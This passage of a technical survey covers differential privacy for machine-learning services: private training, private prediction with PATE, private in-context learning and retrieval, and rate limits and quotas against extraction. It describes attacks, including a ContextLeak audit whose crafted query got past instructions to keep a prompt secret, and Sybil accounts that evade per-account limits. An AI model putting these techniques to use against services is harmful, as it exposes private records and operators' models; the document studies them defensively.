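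Private fine-tuning did not significantly harm GPT-J's performance on material from its pretraining data. The private and ordinary versions scored about the same on 250 articles from that data. Private pretraining lowers scores more. VaultGemma scored 39.5 on the science articles, and GPT-2 XL, which predates those articles, scored 39.1. Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's data mixture but is twice its size, scored 50.3.

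Many papers on private training measure quality by perplexity, which would miss this loss. In this study, the private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one but still got more facts wrong. The 13% improvement in perplexity from choosing a better mixture of public data therefore isn't evidence that the model learned more facts. Private fine-tuning can teach a hospital's model the style and format of clinical notes, but staff shouldn't rely on the model for facts that occur in only a few notes.

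### Trading data, privacy and compute

A scaling law predicts how well a model will perform from its size, its data and the computation used to train it. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) derived such laws for private training in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained BERT-type language models, which fill in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and at 18 noise levels. They then used privacy accounting to calculate the ε each result would correspond to for a given number of people, each contributing one sequence of 512 tokens.

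More computation keeps improving a model trained without privacy as long as there is fresh data, but a model trained with privacy stops improving at some point. After that, only data from more people or a larger ε can improve it further. The table gives the loss at that point (lower is better).

| People in the data | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 |
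| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 |

A loss of 2.26 means that the model is about as unsure of a missing word as if it had to choose among 10 equally likely ones (e^2.26 ≈ 10). A loss of 7.28 corresponds to about 1,450 words. A hospital with 100,000 patients therefore cannot train a useful language model privately from scratch, however much computing power it uses. In every row of the table, training on ten times as many people at ε = 1 gives nearly the same loss as training on the original number at ε = 16. An organisation with a lot of data can thus offer strong privacy with little loss of accuracy, while one with little data has to choose between a weak guarantee and a poor model.

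Private training also favours smaller models. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 training tokens per parameter. For ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues found that the best ratio was usually between 1,000 and 100,000, which means a model at least ten times smaller for the same computation. They estimate that training a billion-parameter model well might require data from a billion people and an ε of about 10. These figures come from one model family and one dataset, and they note that fine-tuning may follow different scaling laws. But VaultGemma's developers refined the method and predicted their model's final loss to within 1%.

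### Where the computing power goes

McKenna and his co-authors estimate the computation in a training run as 6 × parameters × batch size × tokens per sequence × steps. VaultGemma processed 53 trillion tokens in training, which took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation could train a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters. This comparison somewhat overstates the penalty for privacy, since developers often train small models on many more tokens than the rule suggests because small models are cheaper to run.

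Most of the extra compute comes from the large batches. Even larger batches would have improved VaultGemma further, but with sharply diminishing returns. Using all 12.7 billion sequences in every step, with the same ε and δ, would have raised the signal-to-noise ratio per sequence from 0.021 to about 0.33. Around three sequences could then have matched the noise, instead of 48, but the training run would have needed 24,500 times as much compute.

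Clipping each record's gradient separately adds less overhead, though it can use a lot of memory. Ordinary training needs only one gradient for the whole batch. With a billion parameters at four bytes each, every separate gradient takes 4 gigabytes, so each chip can process only a few sequences at a time. Clipping and adding noise take little arithmetic. According to the scaling-law study, clipping needs no matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in training, and the computation needed to add noise doesn't grow with the batch.

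The extra compute that private training needs depends on the software. *Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2024) compares ways of clipping for image classifiers, and the best reduce compute to the level of ordinary training without optimisation. Ordinary training can be optimised too, so some overhead remains. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning several code models with DP at ε = 10, 1 and 0.1 used more energy and took longer than fine-tuning without it. The increases were not statistically significant, and the paper concludes that the overhead is not meaningful, but a test on so few models could easily have missed a moderate increase.

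### Where the loss is small

Private training loses the least accuracy when the model has little left to learn. The software company JetBrains fine-tuned its own code-completion model, with 4 billion parameters, on its internal code. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* reports the model's score on ChrF++, which measures how closely the suggested code matches the real code. The model scored 69.3 before fine-tuning, 75.3 after ordinary fine-tuning on 8 million examples, and 74.8 after private fine-tuning on 80,000. The private model kept 92% of the gain on ChrF++ and 70% to 73% on two stricter measures. It probably learned conventions that recur in thousands of files, and patterns that common survive the noise. The privacy guarantee was weak, however, because at ε ≈ 30 the formula allows a probability to grow by a factor of about ten trillion.

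Medical imaging offers stronger guarantees and more data. The usual measure is AUROC, the percentage chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. In *Private, fair and accurate*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on 153,502 chest radiographs from a German hospital and tested it on 39,809 others. It scored 89.7 without privacy, 87.4 at ε = 7.9 and 83.1 at ε = 0.29. The guarantee was per image, but the 45,016 patients in the two sets together had about four images each. For a patient with four, ε = 7.9 becomes about 32 and ε = 0.29 becomes about 1.2, so only the stricter setting protects patients well.

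The classifier had first trained on another hospital's radiographs, which matters a great deal. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) compared five starting points on 591,884 radiographs from five datasets. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Starting point | Without privacy | ε ≤ 1 |
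|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 63.9 | 52.1 |
| Labelled everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 84.6 | 66.8 |
| Unlabelled web images (DINOv3) | 85.7 | 73.2 |
| Chest radiographs, with private pretraining | 84.4 | 77.2 |
| Chest radiographs, with ordinary pretraining | 87.1 | 82.1 |

Without privacy, starting from any pretrained model was good enough. At ε ≤ 1, the model pretrained on chest radiographs lost 5 points and the one pretrained on everyday photographs lost almost 18. The difference was largest on the smallest dataset, with 12,000 training images, where the models scored 90.5 and 59.4 respectively. Training only small added matrices (LoRA) roughly halved the remaining loss on the two datasets tested.

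The best starting point could also expose private data, because the pretraining radiographs came from patients too. Pretraining on them privately, at ε = 7.9, lowered the final score by about 5 points, but the results at ε ≤ 1 were still better than those from pretraining on either set of everyday images. A hospital could therefore protect both groups of patients and keep a usable classifier.

Private training loses more accuracy on other kinds of medical data. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that accuracy generally stayed acceptable at ε around 10 but often fell substantially at ε around 1. In one study of skin photographs, accuracy dropped from 69% to 61% at ε = 10 and to about 43% at ε = 3.

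### Who bears the loss

A small average loss in accuracy can include a large loss for some people. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups. Their gender classifier was less accurate for black faces than for white faces, and private training widened the gap. They blamed clipping and noise, and the example of the 10 patients with a rare illness shows why.

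Later work found that group size is only part of the explanation. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports an experiment in which accuracy fell by 68 percentage points for an underrepresented class and by 7 for the others. On two datasets of personal records, however, the minority did not always lose more accuracy. In the German radiographs, the loss for each diagnosis had almost no correlation with the number of examples and was greatest for diagnoses that the ordinary model already predicted less accurately. Patients under 30, the smallest age group, got the most accurate results, probably because their images are easier to read.

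The groups that lose accuracy may also get less privacy. The stated ε is a worst case, and a record whose gradients stay well below the clipping limit leaks less than that. Records that are hard for the model reach the limit more often. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) estimates ε for individual records. In a standard set of small photographs, the average ε for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, was 44% higher than for cars, the class with the highest accuracy.

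Operators can reduce the inequality. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy in machine learning, cites evidence that PATE, the method in which teacher models vote, treats groups less unequally than DP-SGD at a similar level of privacy. It also describes several corrections to DP-SGD that helped in experiments but are not guaranteed to work. Good pretraining helps too. In the 2026 radiograph study, the worst-off group was usually patients aged 70 or over. At ε ≤ 1, the score of the worst-off group fell by 5.9 points with ordinary pretraining on chest radiographs and by 17.7 with pretraining on everyday photographs.

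Only five of the 74 medical studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed examined how differential privacy affected particular groups of patients. A hospital that buys a differentially private classifier should therefore ask for its accuracy by age, sex and diagnosis, measured at the ε of the model it will use.

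## Adding privacy noise to the answers instead

A hospital can also train its classifier in the ordinary way, keep the model secret, and add noise to each answer before returning it. Researchers call this private prediction. It suits services whose callers never see the model, because only the answers need protection. However, every answer uses some of the privacy budget, whereas a privately trained model uses all of it during training.

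Dwork and Feldman (2018) formally defined this approach in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*. They applied the inequality of differential privacy to the whole exchange of queries and answers. Each exchange must be about as likely with any one person's record in the training data as without it, even if the caller chooses each query after reading the earlier answers.

Private prediction can need much less data than private training. Suppose the hospital wants to learn a single cut-off, such as the blood sugar level above which patients have a certain disease. Training a private model takes more records as the number of possible cut-offs grows, and no number of records is enough if there are infinitely many. Dwork and Feldman found a way to give one private answer using a number of records that does not depend on how many cut-offs are possible. At ε = 0.1, about 8,900 records keep the average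 error below 5.6%, provided that some cut-off perfectly separates patients with the disease from those without it.

### One answer, step by step

Their general method, subsample-and-aggregate, works with any kind of model. At the hospital it could go like this:

1. Split 100,000 patients at random into 250 groups of 400, with each patient in one group only.
2. Train an ordinary classifier, a "teacher", on each group.
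3. When a query arrives, let every teacher choose a label and count the votes.
4. Pick the answer at random, giving each label the weight e^(ε × votes / 2).
5. Return the label and keep the votes and the teachers secret.

Suppose 180 teachers vote "pneumonia" and 70 vote "no pneumonia", with ε = 0.1 for the answer. The weights differ by a factor of e^5.5, so the endpoint returns "pneumonia" 99.6% of the time. Anna's record is in one group, so it can change at most one vote. If her teacher switched sides, the count would be 179 to 71, and the chance of "no pneumonia" would rise from 0.41% to 0.45%, a factor of 1.1047, which is just below the limit of e^0.1 = 1.1052.

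The noise changes the answer more often when the teachers disagree. With 130 votes against 120, the endpoint returns the majority label only 62% of the time. More teachers would reduce the effect of the noise, but each would learn from fewer patients. The method also struggles with rare illnesses, as private training does. If ten patients have an illness, at most ten of the 250 teachers have a case in their training data, and the others can outvote them.

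### How the cost adds up

Each answer uses the same patients' data, so the privacy losses add up. Under basic composition, T answers at ε each cost Tε in total. Advanced composition takes into account that some losses cancel. It adds a small failure probability δ′ to δ and gives

total ε = ε · √(2T · ln(1/δ′)) + T · ε · (e^ε − 1)

With ε = 0.1 per answer and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the totals are:

| Answers | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
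|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 158 |

Both formulas are valid, so the hospital can use the smaller figure. For 100 answers, the first term of the advanced formula is 5.26 and the second is 1.05. The second term eventually becomes the larger one, because it grows in proportion to T while the first grows with the square root of T. For 10,000 answers the total is 158, which is useless as a guarantee.

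The hospital could use a smaller ε for each answer, but to keep the total ε at 1 over 10,000 answers, it could use only about 0.0018 for each. The voting would then be so noisy that even if all 250 teachers agreed, the endpoint would return their label only 56% of the time. More careful privacy accounting and more teachers would help, but the hospital cannot answer queries indefinitely at a fixed total ε and keep the answers useful.

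Private prediction therefore requires its own quota. This quota protects the patients in the data, so the operator has to count answers across all callers. If 100 clinicians each receive 100 answers at ε = 0.1, each clinician's answers have a total ε of 6.3, but their pooled answers have a total ε of 158. One person with many accounts can pool answers in the same way.

A rate limit resets every hour, but the privacy budget does not renew while the same patients remain in the data. Under a limit of 1,000 queries an hour, a single caller could use up a budget of 10,000 answers in ten hours. The endpoint would then have to refuse all callers or exceed the privacy loss promised to the patients. An attacker can therefore shut the service down without learning anything from the answers.

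### Spending the budget once with PATE

PATE, in which teachers label public records for a student model, avoids this problem. The teachers answer a fixed number of queries and are then no longer used. The student learns only from public records and the noisy labels, so by post-processing it can answer any number of callers without further privacy loss. The original PATE paper, *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), notes that the hospital could even publish such a student.

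In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) reduced the privacy budget needed to release labels. For a set of handwritten digits, they reused the published votes of 250 teachers from the original PATE study. Their program added noise with a standard deviation of 150 to the highest vote count and skipped the query if the result was below 200. Otherwise it added fresh noise, with a standard deviation of 40, to every count and released the label with the highest noisy count. Skipping queries on which the teachers agree only weakly saves privacy budget and avoids many wrong labels.

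| Task | Labels released | ε | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| House numbers | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Census records | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| 150 printed symbols | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

These totals are low because the accounting depends on the votes. When almost all teachers agree, one changed vote is very unlikely to change the label, so the answer adds almost nothing to ε. In another run on the printed symbols, the accounting gave ε = 0.84, while advanced composition would have given 10.14. Because the votes come from private data, the calculated ε can itself reveal something about that data. Papernot and colleagues add noise to it before publication, which raises it by less than half.

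PATE needs a lot of private data, as well as public records that resemble it. The experiment on printed symbols took 5,000 teachers and 65 million images. In the original paper, the number of teachers is expected to grow with the number of possible answers, which is a serious obstacle for a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens.

### When private training does better

An operator that knows how many answers it has to give can compare the two approaches directly. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) makes this comparison at a total ε of 1. On handwritten digits, with simple linear models and δ = 0, subsample-and-aggregate with 256 models was more accurate than the private training methods up to about 80 answers. With δ = 10⁻⁵, private training was at least as accurate for any number of answers.

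With a deep network that classified small photographs, DP-SGD overtook subsample-and-aggregate at about five answers. The network reached 86.6% accuracy without privacy, and even at ε = 5 the best private version was at least 30% worse. Private training has improved since 2020, so these exact crossover points may be out of date.

Private prediction did best with small training sets and at most a few hundred answers. A hospital that wants a second opinion on 50 difficult cases a year might meet those conditions, but a public endpoint would not. Van der Maaten and Hannun suspect that their simple accounting overestimated the privacy loss from each answer, and they suggest using accounting like PATE's instead.

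### Learning from the queries

Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023) proved in *Private Everlasting Prediction* that an endpoint that privately answers unlimited queries needs at least as many training records as a private model does, if its answers depend only on the original training set. The reason is similar to PATE's. A caller could collect enough answers to train a model, and that model would be private by post-processing.

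Their way out is to let the endpoint learn from the queries too. It works in rounds:

1. Split the labelled records into groups and train an ordinary classifier on each.
2. Answer queries with a private majority vote, which costs little when the classifiers clearly agree.
3. At the end of the round, relabel the queries consistently and use them as the training data for the next round.

If the first training set is large enough, each round collects more records than it started with, so the service never has to stop. The privacy guarantee then has to protect the callers' queries as well as the patients' records, because later answers depend on both.

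This is still a theoretical result. The number of initial records needed grows with the square of the complexity of the classification task, and the general algorithm can take impractically long. Privacy holds for any queries, but accuracy depends on queries that come from the same population as the training data. A caller who sends other queries could spoil the training data for later rounds. Naor and colleagues suggest that the endpoint could learn from fresh unlabelled records instead, and *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024) continues the work on robust versions.

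### What audits have found

Auditors can test noisy answers much as they test privately trained models. In *Auditing Private Prediction*, Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) tested PATE and three related methods, including PromptPATE, in which each teacher is a language model with a single private example in its prompt. They added one record to the data, sometimes with a deliberately wrong label, and tried to detect it from the answers. A single answer reveals so little that they needed about 100 million simulated runs per query.

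The strongest attackers repeatedly sent the same query. PATE leaked least, because its random grouping makes it hard to predict how one record will affect a teacher. PromptPATE leaked almost as much as its noise allowed, since one record determines a teacher's whole behaviour. Attackers who could send only ordinary queries learned much less, and almost nothing from PATE. This is reassuring for a PATE student, which learns from ordinary queries.

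Chadha and colleagues also found that the usual accounting for PATE overstates the privacy loss, so it could answer more queries at the same ε. They recommend storing each answer and returning it if the same query is repeated, which uses no more of the privacy budget. An attacker might avoid an exact match by changing the query slightly, so storing answers cannot replace the budget.

### Private text, one token at a time

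Each token in a language model's reply counts as a separate answer, so at ε = 0.1 per token, a 300-token reply has a total ε of about 12 under advanced composition.

PMixED, a method for private next-token prediction, fine-tunes several copies of a public model on separate parts of the private text. For each token, it moves each copy's probabilities towards the public model's until the two differ by no more than a set amount, then averages the adjusted probabilities across the copies. The more tokens the operator wants to release on a fixed privacy budget, the closer each copy's probabilities must be to the public model's.

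In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) measured the effect with GPT-2 Small and about 2,000 Wikipedia articles, at ε of about 1. The public model predicted 24.4% of tokens correctly. Under the more generous interpretation of its privacy budget, PMixED reached 26.4% when the budget covered 100 tokens, but only 24.5% when it covered a million, which removed almost all the benefit of the private text. The chosen set of copies would have reached 27.9% without noise. The small corpus probably hurt PMixED, whose developers reported larger gains on a full corpus.

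Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani propose training 128 copies of the model on overlapping halves of the data and adding noise only where the copies disagree. Their method stayed near 30.9% for up to a million tokens. Its guarantee, PAC privacy, limits what an attacker can infer if the half in use was chosen at random, an assumption that differential privacy does not need.

The difference appeared when the two researchers forced half of the copies to memorise a string. An attacker could not tell whether the copy in use had memorised it, yet the endpoint produced the string about half the time either way. With a small ε and δ, differential privacy would rule this out for a string found in only one record, because it limits how much the output can differ from that of a system that never had the record.

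Running many fine-tuned copies of a model takes a lot of memory. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, says that PATE-style text generation needs more than 30 models in memory at once. Newer methods therefore keep one public model and put the private records in its prompt.

### Private examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A hospital might include 20 past cases with their diagnoses in a prompt and ask about a new one. The answer can then reveal one of the past cases, even though the model was not trained on them.

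In *Private PoEtry* (2026), Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues run the model once for each example, with only that example in the prompt. For each possible next token, they limit every run's log-probability to a fixed range and add the results. They then draw a token at random, with weights that depend on these sums and on ε, much as in the vote among teachers. Across five datasets covering text classification, mathematics and images with text, their method was on average more than 30 percentage points more accurate than earlier private methods.

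Such a gain is partly due to how poorly the alternatives perform. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small Gemma model given no examples sorted 24.8% of news articles correctly, no better than guessing among four topics.

Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, audited several defences for in-context learning. They put a unique string among the examples in half of the runs and sent queries such as "if this string is in your prompt, answer A, otherwise B". Defences that only instruct the model to keep its prompt secret offer no guarantee, and the attack consistently got past them. With differentially private methods, leakage rose with ε. They conclude that existing methods either leak the string completely or lose much of their usefulness. However, they read the private output before any later processing, which an ordinary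 caller could not do.

### Private documents and the meaning of ε = 10

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the endpoint searches a collection of documents for each query and gives the best matches to the model. A hospital could use its patients' notes to answer questions this way. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) compares private versions of RAG and finds that the same ε can mean very different things.

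DPSparseVoteRAG adds noise to each answer. It splits the retrieved documents into groups, has the model propose the next token from each group, and holds a private vote. To save privacy budget, it votes only when the groups do not support the token the model would have chosen without documents.

MURAG, the method in *Private-RAG* (2025), gives each document its own privacy budget and stops using the document when the budget runs out. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot, 2025) similarly tracks the cumulative privacy loss of the examples its search selects.

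DP-SynRAG spends its budget once, on a private synthetic version of the collection, and never consults the originals again.

| Method | What ε = 10 covers | Limit on ε after 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPSparseVoteRAG | One answer | 1,000 |
| MURAG | All answers, for each document | 10 |
| DP-SynRAG | All answers, for each document | 10 |

Advanced composition cannot reduce the figure of 1,000, because the second term of its bound alone exceeds the basic composition bound once ε per answer is above about 0.69. Zhang calculates that even the best general composition rule would lower the figure by less than 0.001.

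The fixed limits in MURAG and DP-SynRAG make them less useful. If MURAG allows each document one use, then by Zhang's calculation a document that matches 1% of queries has an even chance of being gone after about 70 queries. One that matches a quarter of queries will probably be gone within three, so the most useful documents disappear first. DP-SynRAG keeps its whole collection, but later queries can't use anything the synthetic text left out.

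All three methods protect individual documents rather than whole patients. For a patient with 20 documents, ε = 10 becomes as much as 200, unless a closer analysis of the method gives a lower value. The guarantee also assumes that the endpoint does not show its sources. If it displays a patient's note as a citation, the note appears with certainty when it is in the collection and never when it is not, which no finite ε allows.

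Zhang found no justification for ε = 10 from actual deployments, but it is roughly where the methods start to be useful. DPSparseVoteRAG mostly needs at least that much per answer to beat the same model without documents, though DP-KSA, which releases private keywords and lets the model write from those, needs only about 2. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) reports perplexity for GPT-2 on Enron emails, where lower is better. GPT-2 scored 3.31 without retrieval and 2.87 with ordinary retrieval. DPSparseVoteRAG scored 42.17 at ε = 1, 4.22 at ε = 5 and 2.96 at ε = 10, so at the two stricter settings the hospital would do better to leave its documents out.

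### Why rounding and improvised noise are different

Rounding a classifier's scores to one decimal place does not give differential privacy for any finite ε, even though each rounded answer seems to carry little information. Suppose the classifier would give Anna's record 0.96 if it had trained on her and 0.94 if it had not. The rounded answers would be 1.0 and 0.9. An answer of 1.0 is then certain if she was in the training data and impossible if she was not, whereas a finite ε requires any answer that is possible in one case to be possible in the other.

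Noise gives a privacy guarantee only if the operator knows how much one training record can change the answer. For Laplace noise, ε is the largest such change divided by the scale of the noise. Dwork and Feldman show how to use Laplace noise with learning methods that have a proven limit on this change. Van der Maaten and Hannun derive such a limit for certain linear models, but note that deep networks do not meet the conditions. Even on the linear models, adding noise to the outputs gave poor accuracy.

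For a deep network, the operator has to assume that one patient could move a score all the way from 0 to 1. Laplace noise of scale 0.05 then gives ε = 20 for each answer. Reaching ε = 0.1 would require a scale of 10, which is far too much noise for a score between 0 and 1 to remain useful. Voting avoids this problem because one patient can change at most one teacher's vote. Noise near a classifier's decision boundary may still make the model harder to copy, but that is a separate aim from protecting patients' privacy.

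Repeated queries also weaken improvised noise. If the endpoint adds fresh noise of scale 0.05 each time, an attacker can send the same record 10,000 times and average the scores. The average will typically be within 0.001 of the score that the noise was supposed to hide.

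## Rate limits, quotas and the problem of many accounts

An endpoint that adds privacy noise to its answers needs a quota, because every answer uses part of a fixed privacy budget. Most endpoints limit their callers for other reasons. OpenAI says it limits use of its API to stop anyone flooding the service, share access fairly among customers, and keep the load on its servers manageable. How much these limits hinder other attacks depends on what the operator counts and how easily one person can pose as several.

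### What operators count

The hospital can limit use of its classifier by counting requests, but requests to a language model vary too much in size for that to work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a maximum of 922,000 input tokens and 128,000 output tokens per request. An organisation on the lowest paid tier may send 5,000 requests a minute. If OpenAI counted only requests, that organisation could ask for 640 million output tokens a minute. OpenAI also limits the organisation to 1 million tokens a minute, enough for about eight answers of maximum length.

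Counting output is awkward because the length of an answer is unknown when the request arrives. OpenAI counts the maximum length the caller set against the limit, or an estimate based on the length of the prompt if that is larger. A caller who sets a needlessly high maximum therefore wastes part of the allowance. Anthropic's *Rate limits* instead describes counting output tokens as the model produces them.

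Providers also limit requests per day, images per minute, jobs running at the same time, and spending. Google limits how much some Gemini API customers can spend in any ten-minute period. OpenAI also limits how fast traffic may grow. Once an organisation reaches 1 million input tokens a minute, it should increase its traffic by at most 50% every 15 minutes.

The operator then has to decide which requests to count together. The API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request, is the easiest unit to count by, but a customer can usually create several. Google therefore counts per project, Anthropic per organisation, and OpenAI per organisation and per project. An IP address (a computer's address on the internet) is available even for callers without an account, but it identifies them poorly, since a whole hospital may share one address and an attacker can rent thousands. Payment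 cards are harder to obtain in large numbers, but requiring one excludes people who only want to try a free service.

### How a token bucket works

Anthropic enforces its limits with a token bucket. The "tokens" in the name have nothing to do with pieces of text, so this explanation calls them credits. For each account, the server does the following:

1. It starts with a full bucket of C credits.
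2. It adds r credits per second until the bucket is full again.
3. When a request arrives, it checks whether the bucket holds enough credits, which may be one per request or one per text token.
4. If so, it deducts the credits and answers. If not, it refuses the request with an error code (429) and often states how long to wait.

In a period of T seconds the caller can spend the credits that were in the bucket at the start, at most C, and those added since, at most rT. The total is therefore never more than

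C + rT

A caller reaches this limit exactly by emptying the bucket at once and then using every credit as it arrives. Suppose the hospital allows 60 requests a minute with a burst of 60, so that C = 60 and r = 1 per second. A caller can then send 120 requests in the first minute, twice the advertised rate, and 60 + 86,400 = 86,460 in the first day.

A smaller token bucket would smooth out the bursts. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second. This protects the server from sudden load but makes almost no difference to a patient attacker, who could still make 86,401 requests a day at that rate with a bucket capacity of C = 1.

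### Delaying an attack and ending it

Under a rate limit, an attack that needs Q queries takes at least (Q − C)/r seconds from one account. A quota on total use can stop the attack before it is complete. The table compares the hospital's limit of 60 requests a minute with a lifetime quota of 10,000 requests per account. The two figures for copying come from experiments on a classifier of small photographs in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022).

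| Attack | Queries | Time at 60 a minute | With a quota of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest membership test | 1 | None | Succeeds |
| 95% chance of a passage that appears once in 1,000 tries | 3,000 | 49 minutes | Succeeds |
| Copying the classifier with suitable photographs | 8,000 | 2.2 hours | Succeeds |
| Copying the classifier with artificial images only | 20 million | 231 days | Stops at 0.05% |

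The quota stops only the least efficient attack. A lower quota might stop the others, but it would also have to leave enough queries for the hospital's own clinicians. A clinician who sends 30 queries a day uses 10,000 in less than a year.

Few commercial services want a lifetime quota, since they want customers to keep buying. Their quotas renew every day or month, so they work like slow rate limits, and anyone willing to wait can continue. For example, Anthropic pauses an organisation that reaches its monthly spending cap until the first day of the next month, unless the organisation gets a higher limit sooner.

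### Published limits in late 2026

The large providers sort customers into tiers and raise the limits as spending grows. The table shows the lowest and highest standard paid tiers of three providers. Anthropic's figures are for its Claude Fable 5 models, OpenAI's are for GPT-6 Astra, and Google's are from July 2026.

| Provider and tier | Requests per minute | Text tokens per minute | Spending limit |
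|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out | $500 a month |
| Anthropic, Scale | 13,000 | 4 million in, 800,000 out | $200,000 a month |
| OpenAI, Build | 5,000 | 1 million | Set for each organisation |
| OpenAI, Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | Set for each organisation |
| Google, Tier 1 | Shown in the customer's account | Shown in the customer's account | $10 per 10 minutes, $250 in all |
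| Google, Tier 3 | Shown in the customer's account | Shown in the customer's account | $200 per 10 minutes, $20,000 to over $100,000 in all |

These limits still allow copying on a large scale. Suppose someone wants 100,000 answers from GPT-6 Astra to train another model, with 500 tokens in each prompt and 500 in each answer. At the lowest paid tier, the token limit allows 1,000 such requests a minute, so the job takes 100 minutes. At OpenAI's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, it costs $3,000. The per-minute limits barely slow the job, though OpenAI's monthly usage limit for each organisation might stop it.

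Spending limits take effect sooner. A Google customer on Tier 1 who spends $10 every ten minutes reaches the $250 cap after a little over four hours. Per-minute limits mostly determine how evenly a heavy user of a paid API, legitimate or not, spreads the work over the day.

### One attacker with many accounts

A person with A accounts has A buckets, so in T seconds they can send

A · (C + rT)

requests. The 20 million queries that would take one account 231 days at 60 a minute would take 232 accounts about one day. A quota gives way in the same manner. If each account may send 10,000 requests in total, the attacker needs 2,000 accounts. Limits per account therefore set a price for the attack, which is the number of accounts it needs multiplied by the cost of getting one.

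Sybil accounts are accounts that one actor runs to look like many people. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) measured their effect on a shared server. In their system, a small model on the user's device labels an image if it is confident, and otherwise sends the image to a larger model in the cloud. Attackers can alter images slightly to make the small model unsure. This raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9% without any extra requests from the users.

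The cloud server could process about 36 images a second. The researchers simulated 25 honest users and 25 attackers, using processing times measured on real hardware. Each account had a bucket with C = 5 and r = 0.69 per second. In the first test, each attacker used one account to send one image a second to the cloud, which was above the limit. In the second, each attacker split the same traffic among ten accounts, so each account sent one image every ten seconds, well below the limit.

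To measure the delay, they used the time within which 99% of the accepted cloud requests were complete. For honest users who had verified their identity, this was about 1,740 milliseconds without any defence. Separate buckets reduced it to 252 milliseconds when each attacker had one account, but only to 1,730 milliseconds when each had ten. They then tested stronger defences against the 250 attacking accounts:

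| Defence | Delay for verified honest users | Delay for all honest users | Honest unverified requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| A bucket for each account | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| The same, with reserved capacity and priority for verified users | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| The same, with one shared bucket for all unverified users | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

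The shared bucket works no matter how many accounts the attackers open, because a single limit applies to all of them together. The same limit applies to honest users who have not verified their identity, and the server refused more than half of their requests. Those users still got the small model's answer. Gu and colleagues estimate that accuracy across all honest users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

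Verified users hardly needed the shared bucket, since priority alone had protected them. The simulation assumes, however, that no attacker had a verified account, whether their own or stolen. The simulated delays also depend on the server running close to full capacity. With more spare capacity, the same flood would do much less harm.

### Making accounts costly

The hospital can check identity well because it knows its callers. It can limit accounts to clinicians whose employers have signed a contract, and it can confirm each clinician's professional registration. Anyone who wanted 200 accounts would have to recruit or impersonate 200 clinicians. Commercial providers want strangers to be able to sign up within minutes, so they mostly rely on payment and time.

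Anthropic may place new organisations in an "Evaluation" tier with lower limits, which it describes as part of its defence against fraud and abuse. The limits rise automatically as the organisation builds a history. OpenAI moves customers to a higher tier when the customer's total purchases pass certain thresholds. Google requires $100 in payments and three days since the first payment for Tier 2, and $1,000 and 30 days for Tier 3.

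The waiting time helps less than it seems to, because many accounts can wait at the same time. An attacker who opens 100 Google accounts can have all of them on Tier 2 after three days, for $10,000 in total. That money also buys cloud services, which the attacker may have wanted anyway. The delay does give the provider time to notice if the new accounts share a payment card, an address or a pattern of prompts.

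Identity checks also don't stop a verified customer from lending or selling access. The operator can limit each verified person tightly enough that an account is worth little to anyone else. This is easy when all callers do similar work, as clinicians do, but hard when some customers legitimately use the endpoint a thousand times more than others.

### Charging for queries with computation

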